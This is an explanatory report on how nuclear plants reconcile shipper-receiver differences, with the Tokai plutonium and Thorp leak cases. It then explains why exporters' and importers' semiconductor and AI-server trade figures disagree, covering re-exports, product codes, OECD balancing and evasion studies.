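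It also can't reveal an error made by the shipper's laboratory, so the receiver would copy that error into its own books. Coleman recommends that plants choose at least 15 batches at random in each accounting period, take at least two samples from each and analyse every sample twice. The repeated analyses show how consistent the laboratory is, and the differences between samples from one batch show how well the shipper mixed and sampled the material.

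### The American 500-gram rule

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to justify much work. The current US regulation, eCFR's *Special Nuclear Material of Low Strategic Significance*, therefore requires fuel factories to resolve a difference only if it exceeds both twice the combined standard error of the measurements and 500 g of uranium-235. The rule applies to each shipment and, where the factory has obligations to the IAEA, to each batch. Enrichment plants always have to check both shipments and batches.

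For a single cylinder from the example, the limit of error is 358 g, so the 500 g threshold decides whether the plant has to act. For four cylinders, the limit of 964 g decides:

| Difference in uranium-235 | One cylinder | Four cylinders |
|---|---|---|
| 300 g | Within the limit of error | Within the limit of error |
| 400 g | Significant, but below 500 g | Within the limit of error |
| 700 g | Plant must resolve it | Within the limit of error |
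| 1,000 g | Plant must resolve it | Plant must resolve it |

The thresholds are lower for more sensitive material. US regulations set the threshold for material of moderate strategic significance at 300 g of uranium-235, or 200 g of plutonium or uranium-233, according to the eCFR.

In practice, plants may go further than the rule. At the plant Coleman describes, staff investigate every batch whose difference exceeds its limit of error and put the most effort into the largest risks. Differences of more than 500 g in one batch are rare there, even for very large batches. Coleman's rule of thumb is to ignore a possible bias of up to 10 g of uranium-235 in the accounts and to use judgement between 10 g and 500 g. A plant that confirms a loss of material must pursue it and notify the NRC, whatever the amount.

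A weakness of the rule is that a plant with poor instruments has a wider limit of error, so it has to resolve fewer differences. The regulation partly counters this by capping measurement uncertainty for each inventory period. Twice the standard error has to stay below 9 kg of uranium-235 or 0.25% of the active inventory, whichever is greater. However, this cap applies to the plant's overall balance, not to individual shipments.

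### A test that presumes a loss

Another approach is to presume that material is missing until the measurements rule it out. Coleman recommends it for plants outside the United States, which may have no equivalent of the 500 g rule. The plant and its regulators first agree on a quantity that would matter to them, the goal quantity. The receiver then holds the shipment unless:

Difference < goal quantity − k × standard deviation of the difference

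Coleman suggests a k of 2 for roughly 95% confidence, or 1.3 for about 90%. With a k of 2 and a goal quantity of 2,000 g, the plant would accept a difference below 2,000 − 964 = 1,036 g for the four cylinders.

Under the reversed test, imprecise measurements count against the plant. Suppose the standard deviation of the difference were 1,200 g instead of 482 g, and the two plants' figures agreed exactly. The difference of zero would easily pass the ordinary test, but the reversed test would require the receiver to hold the shipment, because measurements that imprecise cannot rule out a loss of 2,000 g.

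With good measurements, the two tests can disagree the other way. A difference of 1,000 g exceeds the ordinary limit of 964 g, so staff would investigate it, but it is small enough to rule out a loss of 2,000 g with the required confidence.

The goal quantity has to be realistic, though. If the plant chose 500 g, it could accept the four cylinders only if the receiver measured at least 464 g more than the shipper had stated, and it would hold back about five out of six honest shipments. To accept 95% of honest shipments, it would need a goal of about 1,760 g. The ordinary test detects a loss of that same size 95% of the time, because reversing the presumption does not make the measurements more precise, and both tests have to separate a real loss from no loss with the same error rates.

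### Small biases that add up

Two well-run laboratories will usually disagree slightly, and in the same direction, for years. Coleman calls small biases between plants "the rule, not the exception". Each laboratory follows its own procedures and calibrates its instruments against standards that have some uncertainty, so neither can know the exact value. Many differences added together therefore almost never sum to zero, even at plants that control their instruments tightly.

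Plants keep a running total of shipper-receiver differences. For each new batch, staff add its difference to the total and its variance to the sum of earlier variances. They then plot the total between limits of plus and minus twice the square root of the summed variance. The limits widen with each batch, so a manager can see whether the total has drifted further than measurement error would explain.

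Suppose the enrichment plant's results are consistently 0.05% higher than the fuel factory's. For one cylinder, that is 38 g of uranium-235, far below the limit of 358 g. The total difference grows in proportion to the number of cylinders, but the limit grows only with the square root of that number. On average, the total would cross the limit after about 88 cylinders, at nearly 3.4 kg.

The right width for the limits is debatable, however. Coleman describes the running limit as equal to the limit for a single shipment containing all the material, but the two calculations differ when systematic errors persist. After 100 cylinders, the summed variances give a limit of about 3.6 kg, while the single-shipment model gives about 19 kg because it lets the systematic errors grow in proportion to the mass. The 3.6 kg limit suits a plant that wants to detect any lasting bias. If the plant wants to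 know whether the bias is larger than normal calibration errors would explain, it should use 19 kg. In this example, the two laboratories would differ by 3.8 kg after 100 cylinders, which would indicate a real bias that normal calibration errors could explain.

To find the source of a bias, the Westinghouse plant keeps one running total for all suppliers and another for each supplier. If every supplier's figures seem high, the receiver's own scale or laboratory is the likely cause. If only one supplier's figures seem high, the problem is probably with that supplier. Staff also track net weight, uranium and uranium-235 separately, because a biased scale would shift the net weights, whereas an isotopic error would show only in the uranium-235.

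Running totals of shipper-receiver differences can also explain MUF. If the receiver's cylinder scale is biased and the scale for its finished fuel rods is not, the factory will seem to gain or lose uranium in processing. Coleman notes that the running total may be the only sign that the cylinder scale is biased, even if staff calibrate it regularly.

The date a total starts from matters because an old bias can hide a new one. Coleman advises starting a new total when a supplier, an instrument or key staff change, or when the plant wants to check whether it has corrected a bias.

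### Tokai's 206 kg of plutonium

The largest documented differences concern spent fuel. The reactor operator calculates the shipper's plutonium figure from the fuel's history, and the reprocessing plant makes the first direct measurement after cutting up the fuel and dissolving it in acid. The shipper-receiver difference therefore reflects errors in the reactor calculation, anything that happens in the first stages of reprocessing, and any loss in transit.

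At Tokai, the difference between the reactors' calculations and the plant's measurements had reached 206 kg of plutonium by the end of September 2002, after 25 years of operation. That was about 3% of the plutonium processed and about 25 times the significant quantity of 8 kg.

A working group from the Japanese government, the IAEA and the plant's operator traced most of it. The science ministry published the results in April 2003 in MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003):

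| Component | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Cumulative difference | 206 |
| Flowed into waste tanks without passing through the measuring tank | −106 |
| Decayed between shipment and measurement | −29 |
| Stuck to pieces of fuel cladding | −12 |
| Remaining difference | 59 |

The 106 kg had travelled with undissolved residue. When staff washed the plant's filters, some of the residue went to the tanks for highly radioactive liquid waste without passing through the tank where the plant measured incoming plutonium. Better analysis found 94 kg in the waste tanks, and another 17 kg had already gone to a plant that turns the waste into glass. The total was 110 kg after rounding, of which 4 kg had passed through the measuring tank.

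The 29 kg had decayed while the fuel was in storage. Plutonium-241, one of the isotopes in spent fuel, loses half its mass in about 14 years, but the accounts had not allowed for such decay before 1994. The operator and Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States developed a device to measure the 12 kg on the cladding by detecting neutrons from the discarded pieces.

The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry attributed the original figure to a computational error. But by the ministry's own breakdown, most of the correction was for plutonium that had gone somewhere the plant did not measure.

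The remaining 59 kg was about 0.9% of the plutonium processed. The ministry considered this reasonable given the errors in measurement and calculation, and the IAEA agreed. But the ministry gave no limit of error. For such a limit to cover 59 kg, the standard deviation of the 25-year total would have to be at least 30 kg, or roughly 0.4% of the plutonium processed. That seems plausible, because errors in the reactor calculations may be biased in one direction for years and would not average out. But 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities, and a slow theft of that amount would have produced the same total.

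The conclusion that nobody had diverted plutonium therefore also relied on seals, cameras and inspections. In January 2003, before the final figures were ready, IAEA Director-General Mohamed ElBaradei said the agency remained confident that no plutonium had been diverted, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had inspected the plant since 1977 but did not agree with Japan on sampling the liquid waste until 1996. MEXT acknowledged that the correction had taken too long and promised to act faster if a similar problem arose.

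Differences are usually much smaller once plutonium has been separated and both sides can measure it. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, lists a shipper-receiver difference of 0.4 kg for the year at Japan's plutonium fuel factory.

### The leak at Thorp

At Thorp, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield, the difference revealed a real loss from the process, although the material stayed in the building. As at Tokai, the starting figure came from reactor records. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006) describes how the plant then mixed, sampled and weighed the dissolved fuel in two large accountancy tanks.

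Normally the two figures agreed to within 0.45%. For a batch of work in July and August 2004, the difference was 0.59%, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Staff did not consider this serious at the time, but the inquiry later thought it could have been an early sign of the leak. On 17 March 2005, the difference for the next period of work came out at 3%.

A second person repeated the calculation independently and got the same result. Staff still suspected a mistake, because the calculation was complicated and the first figures for the most recent period looked normal. They kept the plant running and brought forward the final calculations for the other periods. The results arrived on 13 and 14 April and showed differences of 3.9% and 9%. Staff then looked up old samples from the drainage pits under the tanks and requested a camera inspection. On 20 April, more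 than a month after the 3% figure, they found about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed cell.

The liquid contained about 19 tonnes of uranium by the plant's own mass balance. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the uranium at 22 tonnes, with 160 kg of plutonium, or 20 significant quantities. Workers later pumped the liquid back into tanks, and none of it reached the environment.

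A feed pipe to one of the accountancy tanks had broken from metal fatigue. The tanks hung from weighing devices in the roof so that staff could measure their contents precisely, and designers had removed the blocks that stopped them from swinging. From 1996, operators also stirred the tanks for longer and when they were only partly full, which made them swing more and helped to break the pipe. According to Burrows and colleagues, the operators were testing whether this stirring would make the uranium and plutonium measurements more accurate, which would narrow the limit of error.

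Other evidence had been available for months. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a sample from one of the drainage pits had contained 50.1 g of uranium per litre in August 2004, but a computer link was down and the result reached decision-makers only around the time staff found the leak. No one acted on positive samples from the other pit in November and February. The level gauge had given more than 100 low-level alarms in eight months and was later found stuck at a false reading. The US Department of Energy bulletin *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) notes that staff and managers thought a loss this large could only be a paperwork error, because they regarded Thorp as a new and well-built plant.

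### What an investigation checks

The American rule requires a plant to resolve a large difference but leaves the method to the plant. Coleman's paper and the two reprocessing cases suggest an order that starts with the quickest checks:

1. Staff repeat the calculation and compare the records of both sites. They look for a wrong batch number, empty weight, unit or date and, for plutonium, a missing correction for decay.
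2. They narrow the difference down to a cylinder or batch and to one type of measurement. If the net weights agree but the uranium-235 figures do not, the laboratory results need attention first.
3. They weigh the material again, test the scale with known standards and analyse more samples. The shipper does the same. If the two still disagree, another laboratory can help. In the United States, the New Brunswick Laboratory did this for the Department of Energy, according to NBL's *2003 Calorimetry Exchange Program report*.
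4. They look at earlier shipments. A difference that recurs with one supplier suggests a bias, while a sudden jump suggests a mistake or a loss.
5. They search for material that bypassed the measurement, such as residue in an emptied cylinder, plutonium on scrap or liquid from a leak. They also review seals and camera recordings for signs that someone removed it.

Staff usually consider theft late in this order because measurement and paperwork errors are far more common. This order is efficient if the shipment is in a sealed store, where nothing more can go missing while staff check the arithmetic. But at Thorp the plant kept running, and the staff who worried about the accounts did not yet know about the pit samples. Looking up those samples would have taken less time than recalculating the balances.

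## Why do exporters' and importers' chip figures disagree when nothing is missing?

In 2024 the United States recorded about $10.2 billion more in semiconductor exports to Mexico than Mexico recorded in imports from the United States. That gap is very large for this trade, since Mexico's imports of integrated circuits from all countries came to about $24 billion in 2023, according to TrendEconomy's *World Merchandise Exports and Imports by Commodity (HS)* (2024), which republishes United Nations data. By comparison, the limit of error for the four uranium cylinders was 0.3% of their contents.

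The OECD used this gap as an example in January 2026 and attributed it to how the two countries record re-exports. American companies had imported semiconductors made elsewhere and sent them on to Mexico. The United States recorded these shipments as exports to Mexico, while Mexico recorded them as imports from the countries where they were made.

Freight charges, shipping delays, confidentiality, free zones and product codes also cause gaps. But on routes involving a trading hub, the choice of which country to name as the partner tends to matter most.

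### The country of origin and the last known destination

The United Nations recommends that importing countries record where goods originated and that exporting countries record the last known destination. This matches what each side is best placed to know, since importers usually have to establish the origin for customs purposes, whereas exporters often can't tell where a product will end up. According to the help pages of UN Comtrade, the UN's trade database, the UN standard includes a warning that recording by origin does not let the two countries record the same transaction symmetrically.

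Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells chips for $1.00 million to a distributor in Texas, which sells them for $1.05 million to a server factory in Mexico. Leaving out freight, the three countries would record:

| Route | Exporter's record ($m) | Importer's record ($m) | Mirror gap ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to United States | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| United States to Mexico | 1.05 | 0 | +1.05 |
| Taiwan to Mexico | 0 | 1.05 | −1.05 |

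Two routes have gaps of equal size and opposite sign, even though all three countries followed the rules and every chip arrived. The same pattern would appear if a Malaysian buyer sent Taiwanese AI servers on to China in breach of American controls but declared them accurately at each border.

Statisticians from Canada and China have measured how much this matters for their countries' trade. Canada recorded $48.6 billion of imports from China in 2016, but China recorded only $27.3 billion of exports to Canada. Canada also records the country of consignment, meaning the country that shipped the goods, so it could identify Chinese products that had arrived through somewhere else. The UN Statistics Division's *IMTS Bilateral asymmetries* (2019), a guide for national statisticians, uses the case as its worked example:

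| Step | Canadian imports ($bn) | Chinese exports ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 48.6 | 27.3 |
| Chinese goods that came through other countries | −20.7 | |
| Goods still in transit | −0.2 | |
| Chinese re-exports of foreign goods | | −0.2 |
| Adjusted figure, after rounding | 27.7 | 27.2 |

A gap of $21.3 billion shrank to $0.5 billion, almost entirely because of the first adjustment. About four fifths of the goods shipped indirectly came through the United States, and another eighth through Hong Kong.

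The adjustment works less well for single products, though it explained nearly all of the gap for cars and other light vehicles. Canada recorded $548 million of exports to China and China recorded $6 million of imports, but $544 million of the Canadian figure was re-exports. For mobile phones going from China to Canada, the adjustment reduced the gap from $1,967 million to $687 million, which was still a third of Canada's adjusted figure.

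For video game consoles, the adjustment widened the gap from $304 million to $590 million. China had recorded $804 million of exports and Canada $500 million of imports, and the adjustment subtracted from Canada's figure the $286 million of consoles that arrived through other countries. Chinese exporters may have known those consoles would end up in Canada and said so, in which case both countries' totals included them and nothing needed to be subtracted. The UN Statistics Division recommends settling such cases by checking the original customs declarations and, if necessary, asking the companies.

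A product's origin can be debatable. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026) ruled on the GB300 NVL72, an AI server rack with 72 graphics processors (GPUs). Workers in Mexico put Taiwanese compute trays into a rack, add cooling, power and networking equipment, and ship it to the United States. The agency decided that this work did not turn the trays into a new product, so for tariff purposes the rack comes from Taiwan. But under the North American trade agreement, it qualifies for the same preferential treatment as a North American product. If American statistics follow the tariff decision, Mexico records an export to the United States, while the United States records an import from Taiwan.

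Bare chips have the same problem, because many are made in one country and packaged in another. Miller points out that many of the chips the United States imports were made in American factories and sent abroad only for packaging, which encloses the silicon in a protective case and adds its connections. Malaysia and the Philippines are among the largest suppliers in American import data although they make few or no chips, which suggests that American customs usually treats the packaging country as the origin. If another country's customs service uses the country that made the silicon instead, the two countries will attribute identical chips to different trading partners.

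### Hong Kong and other trading hubs

Re-exports make up roughly 90% of Hong Kong's exports, according to the OECD. In 2023 Hong Kong recorded $157 billion of integrated circuit exports to mainland China. China's imports from Hong Kong are not among the ten largest import flows listed by TrendEconomy, the smallest of which was $17.7 billion. The mirror gap was therefore at least $139 billion, or nearly 90% of Hong Kong's figure.

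China records most of these chips under the places where they were made, mainly Taiwan and South Korea. It even recorded $46 billion of integrated circuit imports from China itself, presumably Chinese-made chips that had left the mainland, often for Hong Kong, and come back.

Hong Kong publishes enough detail for analysts to account for re-exports when trade figures disagree. *The Rising Role of Re-exporting Hubs in Global Value Chains* (Jones, Kobza and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the only economy with comprehensive, high-quality data on both the origin and the destination of re-exports for detailed products. According to the OECD, only about 30% of countries report the value and destination of their re-exports, and about 20% also report the origin. For most hubs, analysts can't subtract re-exports from the figures because the data are unpublished.

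Hubs also change the price. From 1988 to 1998, Hong Kong traders resold Chinese goods for an average of 24% more than they had paid, according to research that Jones and colleagues cite. At that markup, if China recorded a $100 export, an American importer would record $124 of Chinese goods. The $24 gap would remain even if statisticians traced the product perfectly.

Part of this mark-up pays for finding buyers, checking quality and arranging transport. Taxes may explain some of the rest. The same research found higher mark-ups on goods going to countries with higher corporate taxes, which suggests that companies used the resale price to book more of their profit in low-tax Hong Kong. Such pricing can be legal, but it means that a gap in value may reflect a company's accounting more than its shipments.

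### Freight, timing, confidentiality and free zones

Most countries value exports at the port of departure, without international freight and insurance (free on board, or FOB), but include both in import values (cost, insurance and freight, or CIF). This makes the importer's figure larger and so lowers the mirror gap. It doesn't affect shipments to Canada or the United States, which publish import values without these costs.

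Freight and insurance make up a different share of import value for different goods. In the Canadian study, they accounted for an estimated $1.2 billion, or 6.6%, of the $18.3 billion that China recorded in imports from Canada. *Methodology of U.S.-China-Hong Kong Triangular Merchandise Trade Statistic Reconciliation* (Hammer, Jones and Wang, 2013) includes estimates that imply a share of about 2.4% for China's imports from the United States in 2011 and about 1.5% for Hong Kong's. Chips and AI servers are worth a lot for their weight, so their freight and insurance share is probably at the low end.

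Timing matters when goods leave in one period and arrive in the next:

Gap from timing = goods in transit at the end of the period − goods in transit at the start

If trade is steady, the two amounts are about equal and cancel. In 2016, goods in transit accounted for only 0.5% of Canada's imports from China, even though most of them came by sea. Over a month, the effect can be much larger. Suppose $300 million of AI servers leave Taiwan on 30 June and reach Malaysia on 2 July. The June gap rises by $300 million and the July gap falls by the same amount. In the example from the first section, Taiwan exported $900 million of computers to Malaysia in a month, so one shipment of this size would shift the gap by a third of that trade. Adding up several months removes most of this effect, but investigators then have to wait longer for an answer.

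Confidentiality creates gaps because a statistics office may protect a company's business by reporting its trade under "unspecified product" or "unspecified partner". If only one country does this, the other country's record of the trade has no matching entry. No general estimate exists of how large these gaps are. The risk is greatest when few companies trade a product, since publishing a total for one dominant exporter would reveal that exporter's sales.

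Free zones and customs warehouses are areas where traders can store or process goods without paying import duty. Under the general trade system, a country counts goods as imports when they enter these areas. Under the special trade system, it leaves many of them out until they enter the domestic market. If Taiwan exports servers to a warehouse in a country that uses the special system, that country may count them months later, or never if the owner ships them abroad first.

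China uses the general system and includes its bonded zones in its trade statistics. According to Jones and colleagues, the United States counts goods that leave a foreign-trade zone unchanged as re-exports. Neither choice is wrong, but an analyst has to check both countries' rules before concluding that a gap needs explaining.

### Where accelerators sit in the product codes

The HS code for an AI accelerator depends on how much of a computer surrounds it when it crosses the border:

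| What crosses the border | HS code | Ordinary goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| A bare processor | 8542.31 | Phone processors, microcontrollers, laptop chips |
| A card with a processor on it | 8473.30 | Gaming graphics cards and other computer parts |
| A baseboard joining several accelerators | 8471.80 | Other units of computers |
| A complete server or rack | 8471.50 | Servers without accelerators |

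de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, tested how consistently countries use the three computer codes. They are economists at the US Federal Reserve, and they compared American and Taiwanese figures for July 2025. Both countries reported about $13 billion of trade in the three codes combined. But the United States put most of it under 8471.50, the code for complete processing units, while Taiwan reported more under each of the other two.

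American imports were far above Taiwanese exports under code 8471.50, and the opposite was true under 8473.30. Adding the codes together removed almost all of the disagreement, which is good evidence that customs brokers in the two countries describe the same equipment differently. It also shows that exporters' and importers' figures can match well on a direct route, at least for one month. However, the combined total includes more goods that have nothing to do with AI.

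Adding heading 8542 to the other three codes would cover bare chips, but it would also include the chips that go into almost every other electronic product. The United States has a more detailed code for GPUs, but De Soyres and colleagues found that imports under it were far smaller than they expected from the number of chips the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. They think this is probably because the chips arrive already mounted on cards or inside servers.

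No six-digit HS code is reserved for AI accelerators. Countries can add their own digits, and USITC's *Harmonized Tariff Schedule of the United States* (2026) has two lines that come close. One covers GPUs, under 8542.31.00 with the suffix 40. Importers must report the number of chips as well as their value, but a gaming GPU and an AI accelerator each count as one chip. AI chips that are not GPUs would presumably fall under another suffix.

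The other line is new. Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged a 25% duty on some advanced chips, and importers declare them under an additional heading, 9903.79.01. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, the heading covers goods from the three computer codes that contain a chip in one of two narrow performance bands:

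- a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second
- a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second.

*Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, notes that the White House named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as the intended chips. The H100, which has slower memory than the H200, falls outside the bands, and so do the faster chips in the GB300 rack.

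Importers often declare even an H200 under a different heading, because chips that are exempt from the duty have separate ones. Exempt uses include large American data centres, repairs, research and start-ups. The new heading may therefore mostly cover chips that enter the United States for other reasons, such as the laboratory tests that BIS requires before an H200 can go to China. It also applies only to American imports, so Taiwan's export statistics have no matching category.

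A shared international code is unlikely soon. The World Customs Organization (WCO) will introduce the next edition of the HS on 1 January 2028, with 428 new subheadings. The summary of major changes in WCO's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028* covers topics including vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste, but doesn't mention AI chips or servers. Reviews normally take five years, so the following edition would arrive in about 2033.

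### How large the gaps are

For integrated circuits (heading 8542), TrendEconomy's 2023 figures include both countries' records for several large Asian routes. The UN data list Taiwan as "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified". The percentages are relative to the importer's figure:

| Route, 2023 | Exporter's figure ($bn) | Importer's figure ($bn) | Mirror gap ($bn) | Mirror gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
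| Taiwan to China | 47 | 134 | −87 | −65 |
| Taiwan to Singapore | 21 | 39 | −18 | −46 |
| Taiwan to Hong Kong | 43 | 51 | −8 | −16 |
| China to Hong Kong | 57 | 63 | −6 | −10 |
| Singapore to Hong Kong | 29 | 28 | +1 | +4 |

The source gives figures in whole billions of dollars, so each gap could be off by about $1 billion. South Korea's 2023 figures were missing from the database, so there is no Korean figure to compare with the $65 billion of Korean chips that China recorded. The flow from Taiwan to Malaysia was too small to appear among the largest flows.

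The directions of the gaps mostly fit the partner rule. Taiwan makes chips that often travel through other places, so its customers record more Taiwanese chips than Taiwan records sending them. Hong Kong re-exports chips made elsewhere, so it records far more exports to China than China records as imports from Hong Kong. A gap of tens of billions of dollars on either route is therefore normal. The closely matching figures for trade between Singapore and Hong Kong may still contain errors that cancel out.

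Dollar gaps also grow with prices. Tom's Hardware's *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* reports that China's exports of integrated circuits rose 96% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026, to $177 billion, but that much of the increase came from higher memory prices. If a mirror gap had stayed at 10% of this trade, it would have grown from about $9 billion to $18 billion, even if nobody had changed how they recorded or shipped chips. Comparing gaps as percentages of trade avoids this problem, unless prices rise for one kind of chip that the two countries classify differently.

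### Adding Hong Kong to both sides

Statisticians can remove much of the Hong Kong effect by treating Hong Kong and mainland China as one trading partner. Michael Ferrantino and Zhi Wang developed this triangular method in 2008 for trade with the United States, and Hammer and colleagues set out the steps. For goods going east to America in 2011:

| American records | $bn | Chinese and Hong Kong records | $bn |
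|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from China | 399.3 | China's exports to the United States | 324.5 |
| Imports from Hong Kong | 4.3 | Hong Kong's exports of its own products | 0.9 |
| Imports into Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands | −0.9 | Hong Kong's re-exports of Chinese products | 37.1 |
| Total, after rounding | 402.8 | Total, after rounding | 362.4 |

The third American entry is there because the United States includes these islands in its statistics but its partners do not. American imports from China exceeded China's recorded exports by $74.9 billion when Hong Kong was excluded, and by $40.4 billion, or 10% of the American total, when it was included.

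Ferrantino and Wang had already found that a large gap remained after this adjustment. The gap has also varied widely. In 1996 China and Hong Kong together recorded 2.8% more exports than the United States recorded imports. By 2004 the American import figure was higher, by 19.5% of the American total, and by 2011 the difference had fallen to 10%.

Hammer and colleagues used American shipping records to find where the 2011 gap arose. About $17.7 billion of it came from goods that reached the United States through countries other than Hong Kong. The United States recorded $18.1 billion of such trade, so China had recorded almost none of it as exports to the United States. Nearly all the rest came from goods shipped directly from Chinese ports to American ones, which re-exports through a hub can't explain. False declarations might explain some of this direct-trade gap, but so might pricing between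 related companies or different valuation methods.

Trade from America to China needs more adjustments. When Hong Kong re-exports American goods to China, both record them as imports from America, so statisticians subtract them once. They also subtract the American goods that Hong Kong sends to other countries, and the freight and insurance included in Chinese and Hong Kong import values. Hammer and colleagues had no direct measure of freight costs from America to China, so they assumed that these were 60% of the eastbound rate, because sea and air freight is cheaper westbound.

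With these adjustments, the two sides' totals for westbound trade differed by only 1.5% in 2011, but the totals concealed larger gaps for individual products. The HS puts chips in the chapter for electrical machinery and computers in the chapter for other machinery. The remaining mirror gaps for these chapters, as a percentage of the importer's figure, were:

| Year | Electrical machinery, China and Hong Kong to US | Other machinery, China and Hong Kong to US | Electrical machinery, US to China and Hong Kong |
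|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | −10.3 | −29.9 | +3.9 |
| 2003 | −11.8 | −20.0 | +23.9 |
| 2004 | −12.8 | −25.8 | +8.8 |
| 2009 | −16.7 | −10.3 | +4.5 |
| 2011 | −19.1 | −10.5 | −10.4 |

The last column matters most for export controls because it covers American electronics going to China. In 2003 the United States recorded exports 24% larger than the imports its partners recorded. A year later the gap was 9%, and by 2011 the recorded imports were larger. The data are old and cover much more than chips, but they show how much a gap can change from one year to the next, even after careful adjustment. An analyst who treated the average gap as normal would have had several false alarms.

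The same reasoning gives a rough correction for Taiwanese chips in 2023. Taiwan recorded exports of $47 billion to China and $43 billion to Hong Kong, while China recorded $134 billion of imports from Taiwan. If Hong Kong sent all its Taiwanese chips on to China at the price it paid, China's figure includes them and should be compared with Taiwan's combined $90 billion, which reduces the gap from $87 billion to $44 billion. If some stayed in Hong Kong or went elsewhere, the importers' combined total was more than $134 billion and the gap was more than $44 billion.

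Hong Kong therefore explains at most about half of the gap, unless its mark-ups were large. Much of the rest may come from Taiwanese chips that companies packaged or traded in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries before selling them to China. China would record these chips as Taiwanese, but Taiwan would have recorded them as exports to Singapore or Malaysia. Checking this would require data on those countries' re-exports by origin, which few countries publish.

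### What balanced datasets remove

The OECD's Balanced International Merchandise Trade Statistics (BIMTS) apply such corrections to about 200 economies and more than 5,500 products, from 1995 to 2024. The technical paper *The OECD Balanced International Merchandise Trade Dataset (BIMTS)* describes the sequence. The OECD:

1. converts all data to one edition of the HS and corrects likely errors in product codes
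2. assigns confidential trade to the most likely product and partner
3. removes freight and insurance from import values
4. identifies re-exports and reassigns them to the countries that produced the goods
5. balances any remaining difference, giving more weight to countries that report more reliably.

The fourth step depends on what countries publish. If a hub reports the value, origin and destination of its re-exports, the OECD can reassign them accurately. If the origin is missing, the OECD infers the most likely source from trade patterns. If the hub reports nothing, the OECD looks for gaps of similar size and opposite sign, like those in the Taiwan, Texas and Mexico example, and infers that goods travelled indirectly. By 2024 the OECD had identified re-exports worth about $905 billion, or 4% of world exports.

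For an economist who wants to know how many chips Mexico buys from Taiwan, the reconciled figure is probably better than either country's raw figure, but it can remove the evidence that someone looking for diverted servers needs. Suppose Taiwan records $100 million of server exports to Malaysia, but Malaysia records only $40 million of imports from Taiwan, and the other $60 million went on to China. Reconciling the two records can remove the $60 million gap that points to the diversion.

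If Chinese customs recorded the servers as Taiwanese, the Taiwan–Malaysia route has a gap of +$60 million and the Taiwan–China route has a gap of −$60 million. The OECD's method could treat the two gaps as a sign of a detour and move $60 million from the first route to the second. The balanced data would correctly show the servers going to China, but would no longer show that exporters in Taiwan had named Malaysia as the destination, which an investigator would want to ask them about.

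If the servers entered China without papers, there is no opposite gap, and the difference may survive until the final step. In simplified form, that step calculates:

Balanced value = w × exporter's figure + (1 − w) × importer's figure

Here w is the weight on the exporter's figure. If the OECD trusted Taiwan's reporting three times as much as Malaysia's, w would be 0.75 and the balanced value would be $85 million. Using that figure for both countries would remove the $60 million gap. The real procedure balances many flows at once, but it has the same aim.

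The fuel factory avoids this problem by recording its correction separately from the shipper's figure, and trade analysts can do something similar. The OECD says BIMTS should supplement national statistics rather than replace them, and the raw figures remain public. An investigator can start from those figures, subtract freight, known re-exports and goods in transit one at a time, and record each adjustment. On the Taiwan–China route, however, the largest adjustment would still be an estimate of trade that nobody reported.

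## Have mirror gaps exposed evasion in other trades?

Mirror gaps have exposed evasion in several other trades. In 1998, the more heavily China taxed a product, the lower China's recorded imports of it from Hong Kong tended to be relative to Hong Kong's recorded exports. After the European Union restricted exports to Russia in 2022, more than $2 billion of European goods a year left for Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan without appearing in those countries' import records.

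Economists tested whether gaps were larger for goods that someone had a reason to hide, or grew when that reason arose. They seldom relied on the size of a gap alone, because freight charges and re-exports can make almost any gap large. Those two factors don't normally vary with a tax schedule or change on the date of a sanctions law.

### Import taxes in China

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's exports to China with China's imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products. They left out re-exports, which Hong Kong reports separately. For each product they calculated the mirror gap in logarithms and related it to the Chinese tax rate, meaning the tariff plus value-added tax (VAT):

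Gap = ln(Hong Kong's exports) − ln(China's imports)

Gap = α + β × tax rate + error

They estimated β at 2.93, so each additional percentage point of tax widened the gap by about 3%. The average tax rate was 36%.

Suppose Hong Kong records exports to China of $10 million each of two products, which China taxes at 30% and 40%. If China records $12.0 million of the first, the estimate implies that it will record about $9.0 million of the second. The evidence of evasion comes from comparing the two gaps, because the second is only $1 million and the first is in the wrong direction for evasion.

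Negative gaps like the first were common, and the average gap across products was also negative. Fisman and Wei think Chinese customs mistook some Taiwanese and other foreign goods for Hong Kong's own. The constant α accounts for such mistakes as long as they are unrelated to the tax rate. They were probably unrelated, because importers paid the same rate on a product whether it was made in Hong Kong or only passed through, so they gained nothing from the mistakes.

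Much of the evasion consisted of mislabeling products. In 1996 the highest and lowest taxes on similar types of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the mirror gap was 64% larger for the highest-taxed types. After China introduced a uniform rate in 1997, the difference in mirror gaps fell to about 3%.

The same pattern held across the 1998 data. For a given tax rate, the gap was larger when similar products had lower taxes. Fisman and Wei found no sign that importers under-reported total quantities, so most of the goods probably appeared in the Chinese statistics under the wrong code. Adding neighbouring codes together would have hidden this misclassification, although the same step usefully removed the disagreement between American and Taiwanese computer figures in 2025.

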